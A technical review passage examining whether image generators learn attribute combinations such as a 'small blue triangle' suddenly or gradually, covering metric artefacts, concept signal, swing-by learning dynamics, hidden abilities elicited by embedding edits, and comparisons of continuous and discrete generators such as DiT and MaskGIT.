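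"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits, but a score that counted the wrong tokens in the same answers improved smoothly. With a larger test, even the smallest models were better than chance. The paper also examined a collection of supposed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large set of language tasks, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two scores, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

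In their most relevant test, Schaeffer and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify images of handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually with network size. When they required the network to classify several characters in a row correctly, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Joint accuracy on shape, size and colour is the same kind of score, because all three must be correct. However, Okawa and colleagues followed one network through training, while Schaeffer and colleagues compared networks of different sizes.

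A small test set can add to the effect. With 50 pictures, the lowest measurable accuracy above 0 is 0.02. If the true joint accuracy is 0.01, a batch of 50 will contain no correct picture about 60% of the time, so slow early improvement can look like no improvement.

Okawa and colleagues can reply that the accuracy for colour, which is not a product of other accuracies, also stayed low until the final stage of training, so multiplication cannot have created the whole delay. But this reply also weakens their own explanation. If shape and size were already nearly always right by then, as the order of learning suggests, the joint accuracy was almost equal to the accuracy for colour. Multiplying three accuracies cannot explain why colour improved so late, which is what needs explaining.

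The colour curve doesn't fully answer Schaeffer and colleagues' objection either, because it also depends on a cut-off: the probe counts each picture as either red or blue. If the colour of all 50 triangles drifted slowly from red through purple to blue, the accuracy could jump from 0 to 1 as they crossed the probe's boundary. Plotting the triangles' average red and blue pixel values at each epoch would show whether the colour changed gradually or abruptly.

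Later work on language models suggests that an abrupt change is possible. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scores an addition problem by the model's largest loss on any single token, which changes smoothly where an all-or-nothing score would jump. Models trained from different random seeds still fell into separate clusters under this score. The equivalent for coloured shapes would be the largest of the three probes' cross-entropies, which would follow the limiting attribute without a cut-off. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length.

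Two other works dispute how widely the original objection applies. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says Schaeffer and colleagues used too strict a cut-off in part of their BIG-Bench analysis. They counted an ability as emergent only if its "emergence score", which compares the total improvement with the typical step between model sizes, exceeded 100. The survey argues that scores from 20 to 100 might reasonably count too. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites evidence that some abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, whether or not the metric is continuous.

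Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly in 2023 that they were not ruling out emergent abilities, so their objection was narrower than their paper's title suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported cases, and that it remains unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. For new claims of sudden learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score, separating easy cases from hard ones, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Okawa and colleagues separated the attributes from the combinations, which most work claiming sudden learning does not do, but they did not look inside the network.

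### Whether the weakest attribute causes the failure

Even if better measurements confirmed that colour was wrong far more often than shape or size, and that it improved abruptly, they would not prove that colour caused the failure on the small blue triangle. The calculation that perfect colour would raise joint accuracy from 0.19 to 0.93 assumes that accuracy on shape and size stays the same. In a real network, a change that fixed colour might make shape worse, because the same weights contribute to both.

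The cause of a failure can also be something other than the attribute with the lowest accuracy, as it was when every small object in training was a triangle. Similarly, for the small blue triangle, the network might respond too weakly to any third change from the large red circle, and colour might be the attribute it gets wrong only because it draws red by default.

Researchers can test this by making one attribute easier to distinguish before training and changing nothing else, including the number of pictures of each combination. For colour, they can increase the difference between the red and the blue, as later experiments did. They also need a comparison with the original colours but shapes that are easier to tell apart. They should run both versions from several random starting points, since the order of learning may vary by chance.

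If colour causes the delay, a stronger colour contrast should help the model get the small blue triangle right earlier, while making the shapes more distinct should make little difference. If both changes help equally, the delay probably comes from the difficulty of changing three attributes at once. Increasing the colour contrast further should eventually stop helping, because shape or size would then become the limiting attribute.

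## Why colour is learned late, and abilities that the generated images do not show

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tested how colour contrast affects what a small diffusion model learns first. The model learned colour late when the red and the blue looked alike, and first when they looked very different. The team also found that a network could draw a small blue circle well before an ordinary request for one worked. This complicates any diagnosis based on the images alone.

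### Concept signal, with an example in pixels

Let G be the process that turns a list of attribute values z into an image. Park and colleagues define the concept signal of attribute i as

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

This is how much the image changes when the value of that attribute changes slightly. For an attribute with two values, the difference between the two images serves the same purpose. A diffusion model's training loss adds up squared errors over pixels, so learning an attribute reduces the loss more if the attribute changes many pixels by a large amount.

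In an image of 32 by 32 pixels with a black background, a circle covers about 394 pixels if its diameter is 70% of the image's width, and about 72 if its diameter is 30%. For a strong colour contrast, Park and colleagues use an average red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and an average blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), where the three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue light. For a weak contrast, they use (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

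Changing one pixel from red to blue gives a squared difference of 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 with the strong contrast and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 with the weak one. Shrinking the circle around its centre turns about 322 pixels from red to black, each with a squared difference of 0.83 for the strong red and 0.68 for the weak red.

| Change to a large red circle | Strong colour contrast | Weak colour contrast |
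|---|---|---|
| red becomes blue | 394 × 1.28 ≈ 504 | 394 × 0.08 ≈ 32 |
| large becomes small | 322 × 0.83 ≈ 267 | 322 × 0.68 ≈ 219 |

Changing the colour has nearly twice the effect of changing the size when the contrast is strong, but about a seventh of the effect when it is weak. If concept signal controls the order of learning, a model should learn colour first when the contrast is strong and size first when it is weak.

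### Changing the contrast and watching the order change

In the main experiment every object is a circle, so only size and colour distinguish the combinations, which form a square instead of a cube. Park and colleagues generated 2,048 images per combination, each 32 by 32 pixels, with varying positions and backgrounds that the conditioning did not specify. They trained on large red circles (00), large blue circles (01) and small red circles (10), and tested on small blue circles (11). The digits swap places later in the paper, where the results make sense only if 01 means a small red circle, so it is safer to name the combinations in words.

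The exact colours and sizes vary a little around each average. When the team moved the average red and blue closer together, they narrowed this variation in proportion. Otherwise the model might have produced new colours by interpolating between the training colours or extrapolating from them.

The output probe in this study is a nonlinear network, made up of a U-Net followed by a pooling layer and a small classifier for each attribute. It made no errors on its test images. The team averaged the probe's probabilities over 32 images from each of five runs. A colour score of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the circles were blue, or that all of them were purple.

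Park and colleagues measured learning speed as 1 divided by the number of training steps needed to reach 80% accuracy on the small blue circle. A stronger colour contrast made the model learn colour faster, and a larger difference in size made it learn size faster.

They also plotted accuracy on colour against accuracy on size, so each training run traced a path across the square. The path for the small blue circle first headed towards the small red circle when size had the stronger signal, and towards the large blue circle when colour did. In both cases the model began by copying a training combination, which the team calls "concept memorization", and then the path turned suddenly towards the correct corner. The more unequal the signals, the closer the path came to the copied combination and the later the model got the small blue circle right.

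Concept signal predicts which combination the model will copy, because the model gets the more visible attribute right first. The small red circle and the large blue circle both differ from the target in one attribute, so concept distance could not have predicted which one the model would copy.

Park and colleagues reproduce the turn with a simple curve in which the model's target moves from the copied combination z̃ to the correct one ẑ:

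d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂)))

The curve describes the path but doesn't explain it, because the team supplied both the copied combination and the time of the switch, t̂.

#### Why this is better evidence of a cause

Colour could have been learned late in the 2023 study because of how the request encoded it, some property of the network, or chance. Park and colleagues changed the contrast but kept the training combinations, the number of images and the network the same. The order of learning depended on the contrast and could be reversed, so a general weakness at colour cannot explain the delay.

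The team also trained models on object colour, size and background colour together. Changing the signal of one attribute had the greatest effect on how fast the model learned that attribute, and smaller effects on the others. This is evidence against the idea that the difficulty is simply in changing several attributes at once.

The experiment has one confound. The conditioning contains the same red, green and blue values as the picture, so a weaker contrast narrows the gap between red and blue in the requests as well as in the images. Under a strict reading of the definition, the derivative does not change, because adding 0.1 to the requested blue should add 0.1 to the blue value of every pixel in the circle at either contrast. A control experiment could label the colours 0 and 1 throughout and vary the contrast only in the images.

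It is also unclear whether concept signal explains the order of learning in the 2023 study. Changing an object's colour affects the whole object, while a circle and an equilateral triangle with the same area and centre differ over an area equal to a little more than a third of either shape. If the red and blue in that study were as far apart as the strong pair here, colour should have been learned before shape, but it was learned after. Either the red and blue were closer together than that, or something besides concept signal delayed colour.

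### A theory of the order and the turn

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, by Yang, Park and colleagues, offers a mathematical explanation. If a perfect generator draws a picture from a list of attribute values and a perfect classifier reads that picture, the classifier returns the same list. The team therefore replaced image generation with a much simpler problem, the structured identity mapping task, in which a network learns to output its own input.

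The training points form s clusters. The centre of cluster k lies at distance μₖ from the origin along its own axis, and the points spread around it with standard deviation σₖ. Here σ means spread, and μ corresponds to concept signal. The test point lies at distance μₖ along every axis k. With two attributes and an extra cluster at the origin, the origin corresponds to the large red circle, the other two clusters to the large blue and small red circles, and the test point to the small blue circle.

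#### One layer

The simplest network multiplies its input by a matrix W. Under gradient descent, the weight that carries attribute k from input to output follows dw/dt = aₖ(1 − w), where

aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s

If the weights start near 0, the output for attribute k at the test point is approximately

μₖ(1 − e^(−aₖt))

If μ is 1 for colour and 2 for size, with a spread of 0.05 for both, then a is about 0.5 for colour and 2 for size. Size reaches 80% of its correct value at time 0.8, and colour at time 3.2. Doubling the signal therefore cuts the time to about a quarter. A wider spread also raises a, so the theory predicts that more varied examples of an attribute would speed up learning even without a stronger contrast.

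This network gets the order right, but it learns each attribute independently and never takes a detour.

#### Two layers

Yang and colleagues next analysed a network with two linked layers, for which W = UUᵀ. The diagonal entries of W map each attribute to itself. The off-diagonal entries mix attributes, so a request for "small" can also change the colour.

While all entries are tiny, the entry in row i and column j grows at the rate aᵢ + aⱼ. In the example, the rates are 4 for the size entry, 1 for the colour entry and 2.5 for the entry that mixes the two, so the mixing entry grows faster than the colour entry. If the mixing entry happens to be positive, the word "small" in a request for a small blue circle moves the output towards blue, and the test error falls for the wrong reason.

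This doesn't last. Once the size entry w₁₁ is large, and while the colour entry is still close to 0, the mixing entry's growth rate is roughly

a₁ + a₂ − w₁₁(3a₁ + a₂)/2

In the example, this turns negative when w₁₁ passes about 0.77. The mixing entry then shrinks towards 0, the output moves back towards the small red circle, and the test error rises. The output moves towards the small blue circle again only when the colour entry grows. The "swing-by" in the title refers to this detour.

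The same equations can produce a sudden improvement in a single attribute. If the mixing entries are small enough to ignore, each diagonal entry follows dw/dt = 2aw(1 − w), which gives an S-shaped curve. When both entries start at 0.001, the size entry passes 0.9 at time 2.3, while the colour entry stays below 0.1 until time 4.7 and passes 0.9 at time 9.1. A network with more than one layer can therefore improve late and abruptly on a single attribute, even without any multiplication in the score. Colour improved this way in the 2023 study, which multiplying accuracies could not explain.

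Under the theory, a network can also permanently fail to learn an attribute. If a mixing entry starts too large, or if two signals are too similar, the mixing entry can push a diagonal entry to 0 before the diagonal entry has grown, and the diagonal entry then never recovers. Yang and colleagues show a case with signals of 0.7, 1.7 and 3 in which the network never learns the weakest attribute.

#### The test on a diffusion model

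To test the theory, the team trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles. As before, changing the colour contrast reversed the order in which it learned colour and size. The error on the small blue circle fell, rose and fell again, and learning slowed at a roughly exponential rate, as the theory predicts.

The temporary rise in error is the most persuasive of these results, because the team derived it from the simplified task before looking for it in image generation. The support is still limited, because the theory covers only linear networks that copy vectors, without images or noise. It also represents the request and the picture by the same vector, so it cannot separate the effect of similar pictures from that of similar requests, or describe a network that can draw something but does not respond correctly to the request.

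### Drawing a small blue circle before the ordinary request works

Park and colleagues tested whether a network could be in that position. They borrowed a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. A bilingual person who usually speaks one language is still competent in the other. To look for hidden competence, they took copies of the network saved at different points in training and changed how they requested a small blue circle. They used a version of the data with fairly weak colour contrast, on which the model learns size before colour.

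#### Editing the embedding

One method edits h, the vector that encodes the request:

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

To get h_blue, the part of h that points towards blue, the team embedded a strong blue, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and projected h onto the resulting direction. They found h_large the same way, from a large size. α sets how much blue to add, and β sets how much largeness to remove.

Suppose h = (2, 1), the blue direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the large direction is (1, 0). The projections are h_blue = (1.2, 1.6) and h_large = (2, 0). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the edited vector is (2, 1) + (1.2, 1.6) − (1, 0) = (2.2, 2.6). The team tried four values of α from 0.1 to 4 and four values of β from 0.1 to 1.

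#### Exaggerating the colour

Another method is to request a stronger blue without changing the embedding. The normal request in this data set was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The team tried this and four stronger blues, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and reported the highest joint accuracy of the five.

#### Swapping the embedding module

A small module in the network turns the request into an embedding. Park and colleagues took the final version of this module and put it into copies of the network saved earlier in training. If an earlier copy then drew the small blue circle, the rest of the network must already have been able to draw it from a suitable embedding.

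| Request | Runs that drew small blue circles | Approximate start |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary conditioning | some of five | 8,000 steps |
| edited embedding | all five | 6,000 steps |
| exaggerated colour | all five | 6,000 steps |
| ordinary conditioning with the final embedding module | some of five | 6,000 steps |

Editing embeddings and exaggerating colours began to work at the sudden turn in the path. The team concluded that the network acquires the ability to combine size and colour at the turn, and learns in the next phase to connect ordinary requests to that ability.

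The swap supports this account only for some runs. Its failures are hard to interpret. If a run never learned to respond to the ordinary request, its final module might be faulty too. The rest of the network may also have changed along with the module, so that an earlier copy of the network could not use the later module. Park and colleagues say only that the module and the U-Net "might" have separate roles in some runs.

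#### What this means for output probes

Between about 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the network could already draw small blue circles, but the conditioning did not activate that ability. An output probe would correctly find that the circles had the wrong colour. From that result, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network could not yet combine blue with a small circle, and collect more blue images. In the runs where the ordinary request never worked, the probe would have detected the wrong colour until the end of training.

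The limiting attribute found by an output probe is therefore the one that goes wrong under a particular kind of request. To learn whether the network lacks the ability, researchers have to change the request or the activations and check the images again. Okawa and colleagues did not do this in 2023, so the errors in their small blue triangle could mean either that the network lacked the ability or that the request failed to elicit it.

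Models can fail to generalize even when the conditioning encodes each attribute separately. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) gave the generator the encodings of two attributes as separate tokens, so the encoder could not blend them. Their models still did worse on held-out pairs as the team held out more of them. A blended embedding cannot have caused these failures, though the generator may have processed the separate tokens incorrectly.

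Jeong and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of this kind mostly used single objects and continuous inputs such as colour values. Exaggerating the colour relies on continuous inputs, since a researcher can ask for a bluer blue by changing a number. There is no equally natural way to exaggerate a colour that is one of ten categories.

### Does the search supply the answer?

A sceptic could say that the researchers, not the network, produced the small blue circles. They tried 16 settings of α and β and used a classifier that recognizes small blue circles to find settings that worked. For the exaggerated colours, they reported the best of five settings. One of the five was ordinary conditioning, so the method could not do worse than that, apart from sampling noise.

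Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates accuracy, but it could hardly make a network that had never drawn a small blue circle succeed consistently in five runs. A choice among 16 settings also carries only four bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The edit adds blue and removes largeness, as the request already specified, and the team needed no pictures of small blue circles to construct it.

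Park and colleagues' main reply is that none of the settings works before the transition. If the search itself supplied the answer, it should also have succeeded on a network trained for 3,000 steps. They also tried classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the conditioning and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Guidance too helped only after the transition, and the sudden turn remained at every strength they tried.

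This reply shows that something in the network changed, but the network's response to colour requests may have started too weak and grown gradually. On a scale where the average training red is −1 and the average blue is +1, the strongest request for blue is 4.5. Suppose the colour of a small circle is −0.5 + g × request, where g measures how strongly the network responds. Suppose also that the probe classifies anything above 0 as blue.

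| Response g | Ordinary request (1) | Strongest request (4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40, red | −0.05, red |
| 0.2 | −0.30, red | 0.40, blue |
| 0.6 | 0.10, blue | 2.20, blue |

As g rises smoothly, every setting fails at first, then the exaggerated request succeeds, and later the ordinary request does too, so this sequence doesn't require a hidden ability to appear all at once. The similar timing of the two methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because setting α to 4 multiplies the blue part of the embedding by 5, close to the factor of 4.5 for the strongest colour request.

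Researchers could test whether the change was sudden or gradual by trying much stronger requests before step 6,000. They could also choose α and β on one held-out combination and test them on another, which would address the worry about searching for these values. Whether the change was sudden or gradual, the model at step 6,000 could already draw a small blue circle, so the practical warning about output probes still holds.

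The sceptic's objection is stronger against *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, in which Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) used images of the target combination to find their interventions. Each image shows one coloured shape partly behind another, and the full data set has 1,000 images of each of 54 combinations. The researchers froze a trained network and searched for a vector that reduced its error on images of the target combination, then added the vector to either the text embedding or the narrowest layer of the U-Net.

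In one of their training sets, the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompting did not separate the two attributes, but adding vectors to the text embedding did, with moderately high accuracy. In another training set, squares appeared at the back but never in front. Prompting failed here too, but adding a vector produced a square in front, with the other attributes also correct, in over half the images.

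Because the search used pictures of the target, the vectors may have supplied information that the network lacked. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such pictures, which may be hard to find for real data. But what the network had learned in training still limited the search. When the training captions named fewer than two of the four attributes, average accuracy stayed below 0.30 even with the added vectors.

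### Captions that leave out the colour

Captions often leave out attributes that people take for granted. Few people write "red strawberry", for example. Park and colleagues show an advanced image generator drawing a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To study this in a controlled setting, they trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in some of the captions for red triangles. They then asked for a blue triangle, with no words hidden in the prompt.

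The more captions lacked the word "red", the longer the models took to reach 80% accuracy. The triangles also changed colour, from blue when no captions lacked it, through purple, to red when all of them did. When every "red" was hidden, the captions gave the model no information to separate being red from being a triangle.

An output probe would again show colour to be the limiting attribute, although the contrast between red and blue had not changed. Concept signal, as measured in the pixel example, depends only on the images, so it would not reveal this cause.

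Exaggerated requests also helped when half the captions were masked. They reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps. Half the captions for red triangles still named the colour, which may be why exaggerated requests worked better here than the interventions by Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, who removed attributes from every caption.

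### Women with hats

Park and colleagues also looked for hidden abilities in a model trained on the CelebA photographs. The attributes were gender and whether the person wore a hat, and the held-out combination was a woman with a hat. After 2 million training steps, the model still mostly generated women without hats when prompted for this combination. But when the team edited the embedding, the model generated women with hats, and accuracy with this method rose after about 500,000 steps.

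In the circle runs that eventually succeeded, the ordinary request started working about 2,000 steps after the edited one. Here the gap lasted for the remaining 1.5 million steps and might never have closed. Someone who looked only at ordinary outputs would have concluded that the model could not combine women with hats.

A second experiment with faces had a less clear result. The team trained a model on 30,000 photographs for each combination of gender and smiling except smiling women. The model first drew women who were not smiling, and then its path turned. According to the main text, it went on to generalize, but according to the appendix, it had not fully done so after 2 million steps. The appendix is more specific, so it is probably more reliable.

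The team suspects that gender has a stronger concept signal than smiling, which would explain why the model got it right first. They cannot check this as they could with circles, because nobody knows the process that generated the photographs, so nobody can change one attribute and keep the rest of the image the same.

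## Tracing failures of later image generators to the training objective and the data

The experiments on coloured shapes and circles all used diffusion models, so they could not show whether other kinds of image generator struggle with the same combinations. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of generator on the shapes from the 2023 study, a data set they call Shapes2D. When they requested the small blue triangle, a diffusion model drew it correctly 96.9% of the time, and a model of another common type did so 0.7% of the time. Both had trained on the same four combinations, so neither concept distance nor the number of blue images can explain the gap.

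### Continuous and discrete outputs

The diffusion model is DiT (Diffusion Transformer), and the other is MaskGIT (Masked Generative Image Transformer). Both work on compressed images. A separate network, the tokenizer, compresses each training image and turns the generator's output back into pixels.

DiT works on a compressed image, which is a grid of real-valued vectors. It learns to predict the noise in these vectors using the same squared-error loss as the 2023 model.

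For MaskGIT, the tokenizer replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed codebook, so the image becomes a grid of code numbers, or tokens. Training hides some of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the visible ones. If M is the set of hidden positions and zᵢ is the token at position i, the loss is

L = −E[Σ_{i∈M} log p(zᵢ | visible tokens)]

To make a new image, MaskGIT starts with every token hidden and fills in the ones it is most confident about first.

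The two losses treat near misses differently. Suppose entries 17 and 18 in the codebook are almost the same blue and entry 40 is red. If the correct token is 17 and the network gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, whether the other 0.9 goes to the similar blue or to red. A squared error would be small for the similar blue and large for red.

### Changing one design choice at a time

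DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways. To find out which difference matters, Farid and colleagues also trained two models that lie between them, MAR and GIVT.

| Model | Hides part of the image in training | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | no | continuous | squared error on the noise |
| MAR | yes | continuous | squared error on the noise, for each hidden part |
| GIVT | yes | continuous | likelihood under a mixture of bell curves |
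| MaskGIT | yes | discrete | cross-entropy over codebook entries |

MAR drew the held-out combinations well by the end of training, so hiding parts of the image does not cause the failure. GIVT did somewhat worse than MAR, and MaskGIT did much worse than GIVT. Farid and colleagues conclude from this that continuous outputs matter more than the exact form of the loss.

The type of tokenizer made little difference to DiT's final accuracy, but accuracy rose gradually with a continuous tokenizer and more abruptly with a discrete one. The team scored both versions the same way, so an all-or-nothing score cannot be the only reason some learning curves look sudden.

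The team also ruled out several simpler explanations. MaskGIT still failed on the small blue triangle when they varied its learning rate, depth, batch size and training time. Filling in the tokens in random order lowered its average accuracy on held-out combinations from 39.5% to 28.8%. Filling in many tokens at once was not the cause either, since among models that produce an image one token at a time, a discrete version drew the small blue triangle correctly 6.2% of the time and a continuous version 46.9%.

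GIVT and MaskGIT differ in their inputs as well as their outputs, which weakens the comparison between them. GIVT receives the vectors before the tokenizer rounds them to codebook entries, while MaskGIT receives the rounded codes. The team treats the two differences as a single design choice because each loss works only with its own kind of data. In a separate experiment on videos, DiT received embeddings of the rounded codes and still generalized. Rounding the input therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause the failure, and the discrete output is the more likely cause.

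MaskGIT's 0.7% is also far below the 12.5% expected from random guessing, so it must consistently draw something other than a small blue triangle. Farid and colleagues report joint accuracy, not the accuracy for each attribute, so we can't tell from their results which attribute MaskGIT gets wrong.

### More colours, shapes and sizes

Shapes3D is a larger data set of rendered objects in coloured rooms. The team used ten colours, three shapes and eight sizes, which give 240 combinations, and sorted these into eight groups. A digit of 1 means indigo, purple or pink for colour, a sphere for shape, and the last two steps of the scale for size. The digits presumably follow the paper's order of colour, shape and size.

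| Group | Distance to nearest training group | DiT | MaskGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 100% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 94.0% |
| 010 | 0 | 100% | 94.7% |
| 001 | 0 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 101 | 1 | 100% | 79.5% |
| 110 | 1 | 100% | 62.6% |
| 011 | 1 | 100% | 58.9% |
| 111 | 2 | 100% | 30.0% |

MaskGIT did much better on 111 here than on the small blue triangle. If it trained on every combination in the first four groups, it saw 190 of the 240, compared with four of eight in Shapes2D. That wider coverage would probably have helped.

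If the digits follow the presumed order, the two lowest scores at distance 1 both involve spheres. Shape might be the limiting attribute, but the scores could also be low because the model draws spheres correctly in the wrong colour, and the paper mentions wrong colours among MaskGIT's errors. Separate scores for the three attributes would show which one is limiting.

The difference is less clear on more natural images. For CelebA faces, the team generated 100 images of a held-out combination at distance 2 and checked whether the most similar real photograph showed the same combination. It did for 27% of DiT's images and 21% of MaskGIT's, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 images. With the five most similar photographs, the gap was larger (36% and 16%).

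For driving videos, the held-out combinations were right turns by day and left turns by night. A continuous model matched the intended combination 47% and 43% of the time, respectively, and a discrete model 18% and 14%. Chance was about 17%. But the discrete model's videos were also much less realistic than the continuous model's for combinations in the training data, so part of its disadvantage may be that it makes worse videos in general.

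### Coarse and incomplete conditioning

In the main experiments, the conditioning contained exact values, such as the object's hue. Captions are rarely that precise. Farid and colleagues tested how DiT behaves when trained with coarser or less complete conditioning.

Replacing the exact values with two-way labels such as red or blue made some held-out combinations fail. Keeping the exact values but leaving out each attribute 10% of the time made several fail. Doing both gave the worst results. Yet if the omissions were independent, about 73% of the training images (0.9³) still came with all three attributes. A typical error was drawing a large red triangle when asked for a large blue one. Every image request included all three attributes, so the problem arose in training.

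Park and colleagues found that hiding the word "red" in captions slows learning. In this study, the team extended that finding by hiding all three attributes at random, so no single one was always missing.

The team then replaced the attribute values with text encoded by CLIP. In the table, "partial text" means that some training descriptions left out attributes.

| Model | Conditioning | Training combinations | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
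|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | attribute values | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| DiT | full text | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| DiT | partial text | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |
| MaskGIT | attribute values | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |
| MaskGIT | full text | 84.1% | 52.0% | 1.6% |
| MaskGIT | partial text | 85.2% | 19.9% | 0.3% |

Switching to text lowered DiT's accuracy even on the training combinations, so part of the drop is unrelated to new combinations. Comparing full with partial text is more informative because DiT's accuracy on training combinations barely changed, while its accuracy on the small blue triangle fell from 48.4% to 1.6%.

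A DiT trained on partial text and a MaskGIT trained on exact values therefore look almost equally bad at drawing small blue triangles. Better descriptions would probably fix only the DiT, and a researcher could not tell from output probes alone which of the two problems a model has.

### Adding a continuous loss to MaskGIT

MaskGIT generates images faster than DiT, so Farid and colleagues tried to repair it while keeping its discrete tokens. They added a second loss based on JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which trains a network to predict its own hidden activations.

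At a chosen layer, a small extra network takes the activations for some parts of the image and predicts the activations for other parts. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the model, and the loss does not adjust them directly, which stops the model from succeeding by making all its activations the same. The total loss is

L = L_MaskGIT + λ·L_JEPA

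with λ set to 0.6 after trying several values.

The new loss clearly improved accuracy on held-out combinations in Shapes2D, especially the small blue triangle, but did not close the gap with the continuous models. On videos of moving cubes and spheres, the gain depended on how many layers the loss was applied to. The highest accuracy on the combination at distance 2 was about 27% with one layer, 37% to 38% with two and 54% to 56% with three. With four layers it fell to 47%. Applying the loss to layers 7, 9 and 11 worked best.

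The team changed only the loss, so this is good evidence that the objective matters. It is weaker evidence that continuity is the reason, because the extra loss also gives the network a second task. Adding a discrete prediction task at the same layers would test whether any second task helps.

### Attention heads and neurons in the repaired model

Many of Farid and colleagues' curves are labeled "linear probe accuracy", which they measured by applying probes to generated images rather than to the generator's hidden layers. To study the hidden layers of MaskGIT, they switched off parts of the network and measured the effect.

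They started with attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of an image. They gave the model two images that differed in one attribute, such as a large red square and a large blue one, and measured the similarity of the model's summary vectors for the two images. Then they switched off one head and measured again. If the similarity changed by more than 0.005 for more than one attribute, they counted the head as "polysemantic", meaning it mixes attributes. The model with the JEPA loss had fewer such heads.

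That count is hard to interpret because a head that affects no attribute also doesn't get the label. The new loss might also make the summary vector more or less sensitive to removing any head, in which case the same cut-off of 0.005 would mean different things in the two models.

Next, the team looked for the neurons in each block of the network that mattered most for each combination. According to the appendix, they set each neuron's output to 0 and kept the 10% with the largest effect. The main text describes a different procedure, which corrupts activations and then restores one neuron at a time. They compared the sets for two combinations with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 10% would score about 0.05. The JEPA loss reduced the overlap across layers, most for combinations that differed in both of the attributes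 compared.

The most informative test removed the neurons that distinguished combinations differing only in colour or only in shape. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy at distance 2, in percentage points.

| Model | Combinations tested | Colour neurons removed | Shape neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT with JEPA | differing in colour | 38 | 6 |
| MaskGIT with JEPA | differing in shape | 5 | 41 |
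| standard MaskGIT | differing in colour | 18 | 14 |
| standard MaskGIT | differing in shape | 15 | 17 |

In the repaired model, colour and shape depend on largely separate sets of neurons. In the standard model, removing either set damages both attributes about equally. This is stronger evidence about how the network generates images than a probe's accuracy would be, because the team intervened on the network.

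The JEPA result doesn't show that separate neurons cause better generalization, because the JEPA loss changed both the neurons and the accuracy, and one may not have led to the other. To test this, researchers would have to separate the neurons by some other method and see whether accuracy on held-out combinations improved. They should also remove the same number of neurons at random, to check whether the damage depends on which neurons they remove.

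The accuracy drops of 14 to 18 points could not have been measured on the small blue triangle in Shapes2D, because standard MaskGIT drew it correctly only 0.7% of the time. The test must have used other data, which the paper does not name, and the size of the drops is hard to judge without the starting accuracies. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that they "can only speculate about the mechanism". They guess that continuous losses make it easier for a network to keep attributes separate between its input and its output.

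### Whether the output probes can be trusted

All the accuracies on coloured shapes depend on classifiers labelling the generated images correctly. Farid and colleagues trained their classifiers on all eight combinations, and the code from the 2023 study does the same. This does not help the generators, because they are not trained on the classifiers' training images.

Suppose instead that a researcher trains a linear shape probe on only the four training combinations, so that being small or blue counts as evidence for a circle. For simplicity, the probe takes three numbers as input instead of pixels, one each for shape, size and colour, coded 0 or 1 as on the cube. Suppose its weights are 4 for shape, −2 for size and −2 for colour, with a constant of −1. A positive score means "triangle".

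| Image | Used to train the probe | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| large red circle | yes | −1 | circle |
| large red triangle | yes | 3 | triangle |
| small red circle | yes | −3 | circle |
| large blue circle | yes | −3 | circle |
| small red triangle | no | 1 | triangle |
| large blue triangle | no | 1 | triangle |
| small blue triangle | no | −1 | circle |

The probe correctly classifies all four training combinations and the triangles at distance 1, but it classifies a perfect small blue triangle as a circle. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the generator fails at distance 2 and that shape is the limiting attribute.

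In this simplified case, very long training would eventually make the weights for size and colour negligible, because the boundary that leaves the most room between the two classes does not depend on either. This is not guaranteed when the input is thousands of pixel values. Training on all eight combinations avoids the problem, but it requires real images of the held-out combinations. These are easy to render, but photographs of them may be hard to find.

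#### Borderline answers

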